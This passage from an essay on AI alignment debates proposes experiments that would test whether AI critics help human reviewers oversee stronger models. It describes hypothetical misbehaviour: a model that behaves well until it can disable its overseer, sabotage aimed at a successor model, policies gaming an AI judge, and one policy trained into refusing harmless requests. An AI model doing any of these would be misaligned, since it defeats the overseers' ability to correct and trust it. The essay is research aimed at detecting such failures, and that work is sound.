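Among the skeptics, Bowkis and colleagues are the most specific. They write that solving the problems they identify would make automated alignment research more likely to succeed. Researchers would have to show that training on easier tasks carries over predictably to fuzzy ones, or find an oversight protocol that can combine correlated evidence. Bowkis and colleagues also leave open whether people judge the parts of a hard question better than the whole, so good evidence on that should change their view too.

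Christiano, who holds parts of both positions, asked Wentworth for an example of a software vulnerability that stays hard to confirm after someone has pointed it out, and said that such an example would make him more pessimistic. In his 2022 discussion with Alfour, he also described an experiment that he thought would persuade AI companies to slow down. In a safe test environment, an overseer corrects a model whenever it cheats, but a sufficiently capable model can disable the overseer. The alarming result would be a model that behaves well until it can disable the overseer, then disables it without any earlier failed attempts. Alfour doubted that a result from a test environment would convince anyone.

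That experiment also comes closest to safely testing Yudkowsky's expectation that oversight will seem to work until the first dangerous system. If models in many such environments made clumsy attempts first, people would have some reason to expect a warning. Yudkowsky could reply that a model able to kill everyone would differ from all of them, and he doesn't appear to have named any result that would reassure him before such a model exists. A commenter with a similar outlook urged optimists to describe one hopeful future to Yudkowsky in full detail, and expected the debate to benefit. No experiment could satisfy that request, because it asks for a better argument.

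Hubinger concedes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models are pretty well aligned. He thought it would be a close call whether to prefer what Claude 3 Opus or a median person would want after ideal reflection. He has also lowered his forecast for misalignment that comes from pre-training alone. He still worries about larger jumps between generations of models, so he should become more optimistic if each model kept catching as much of its successor's sabotage as the last one did.

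Wentworth says his view is testable but hasn't said how many audits would have to find no serious flaws to change his mind. For such audits to be fair, a team would have to choose the projects at random and decide what counts as a serious flaw before looking for any. Otherwise, either side could choose a definition that suits its view after seeing the flaws.

Greenblatt's doubt is the hardest to answer with evidence because it concerns arbitrarily powerful models, and no finite set of tests can cover them all. But if oversight passed the subversion tests he wants researchers to run, he should become more confident in it for the range of models tested. His forecasts for April 2027 don't address how far oversight scales.

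### Experiments that could separate the two views

Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes an early version of the test, in which specialists supply the answers used to grade non-specialists on tasks that current AI systems also fail. For example, if non-specialists are right 55% of the time alone and 76% with a critic, while specialists are right 85% of the time, the critic has closed 70% of the gap between the two groups. Supporters should expect that share to hold up as the policy becomes more capable, and skeptics should expect it to fall, especially after training. The design becomes harder to use as models improve, because specialists reliably beat them on fewer tasks.

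Planting errors in a body of papers can distinguish the two views more sharply if researchers separately count ordinary mistakes inside a paper, such as a bug or a mislabeled result, and hidden assumptions that several papers share. They would measure what fraction of each kind reviewers catch with and without a critic. Both sides should expect critics to help with ordinary mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues' argument implies that critics will help much less with shared assumptions. If critics helped about equally with both, that would count against the argument.

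The reviewers could also try another of Bowkis and colleagues' proposals, in which an agent condenses a large body of research into a few new papers. A second agent tries to predict the original conclusions from those papers alone, and the condensed papers are scored on how accurate its predictions are. Supporters should expect reviewers to find more shared assumptions in the shorter collection. A skeptic would worry that the first agent had carried a shared assumption over and discarded the details that could expose it.

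For fuzzy tasks where no specialists can supply answers, researchers could train against a small judge and score the work with a stronger one, as Kenton and colleagues suggest. Supporters should expect the stronger judge's scores to fall if the policy trains without a critic, but not if a critic trains alongside it. Skeptics should expect the scores to rise in both cases while the work gets worse, as happened with the policy that refused harmless requests. Researchers could first test the stronger judge on mathematics, where they know the answers. If it misses the tricks that fool the small judge there, its high scores on fuzzy tasks are weak evidence that the work is good.

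### One experiment in full

The experiment below combines finished research with a widening capability gap and training pressure. Its numbers are only suggestions, but both sides would have to agree on them before anyone saw a result.

The researchers collect machine-learning projects that finished after the training cutoff of every model in the experiment and whose findings other teams later confirmed or overturned. Newer models leave fewer such projects, so it helps to include an older model. The policy receives a project's early notes, code and data, and writes a report that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether an effect will persist in a larger model. The reviewers, machine-learning engineers who don't know how the project turned out, decide whether the report's conclusion is right.

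The experiment uses two policies. On a separate set of questions, the weaker policy is right about as often as reviewers working alone, and the stronger one is right 20 percentage points more often. Each policy has two versions, one untrained on the task and one trained at length against an AI judge that receives a critic's output. The critic is always as capable as the policy and is trained whenever the policy is. The researchers set any limits on the critic's output before the experiment, because a limit chosen after seeing the results could make the critic look better than it is.

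This gives four conditions. For each, the researchers select 300 reports with right conclusions and 300 with wrong ones, so a reviewer who approved everything would score 50%. Two people review each report for two hours, one alone and one with the critic. The main measure is the gain, meaning the difference in accuracy between reviewers with the critic and reviewers without it. If reviewers are right about 70% of the time, the margin of error on the gain is

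1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 600) = 0.052, or 5.2 points

The critic passes a condition if its measured gain is above 5 points by more than that margin, and fails if the gain is below 5 points by more than that margin. A measured gain of more than about 10 points therefore passes, one of less than about zero fails, and anything between is inconclusive. A critic with a true gain of 15 points would pass about 96% of the time, but one with a true gain of 10 would pass slightly less than half the time. Because questions from the same project are likely to resemble one another, the researchers would probably need more than 600 reports per condition.

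| | No training against the judge | Long training against the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Policy about as able as the reviewers | Both sides expect a pass | Supporters expect a pass, and skeptics are divided |
| Policy much more able than the reviewers | Supporters expect a pass, and Wentworth's argument suggests a failure | Supporters expect a pass, and many skeptics expect a failure |

Which conditions the critic fails matters as much as how many it passes. If it failed only with the stronger policy, with or without training, the gap would be the likely cause. If it failed with both policies but only after training, judge hacking would be a better explanation. A failure in the easiest condition would surprise both sides and, by Leike's rule about easy mode, should worry supporters most.

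Reviewers also state how confident they are, so the researchers can check whether oversight fails without anyone noticing. If reviewers with the critic were right less than, say, 75% of the time when they were at least 90% confident, skeptics would have evidence of unnoticed failure even if the critic had improved overall accuracy. The researchers should also compare the reviewers with the AI judge from training, since a trick that fools an AI judge may not fool a person. If the AI judge failed where people did well, supporters could claim success for human oversight but not for the AI judges that developers are likely to use during training.

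The four conditions require 4,800 reviews, or 9,600 hours. At $100 an hour, that comes to $960,000, less than 1% of Resolution's grant. Finding the projects and confirming how they turned out would probably cost more. The experiment would also leave out conceptual research, which rarely has a later result to check against.

The two sides would also have to say beforehand what a failure would mean. Leike could respond to a failure in the hardest condition by returning to research that has a score, and Greenblatt could say that the stronger policy was already beyond the range where he expects critics to work. Either reply would be fair if stated before the first review.
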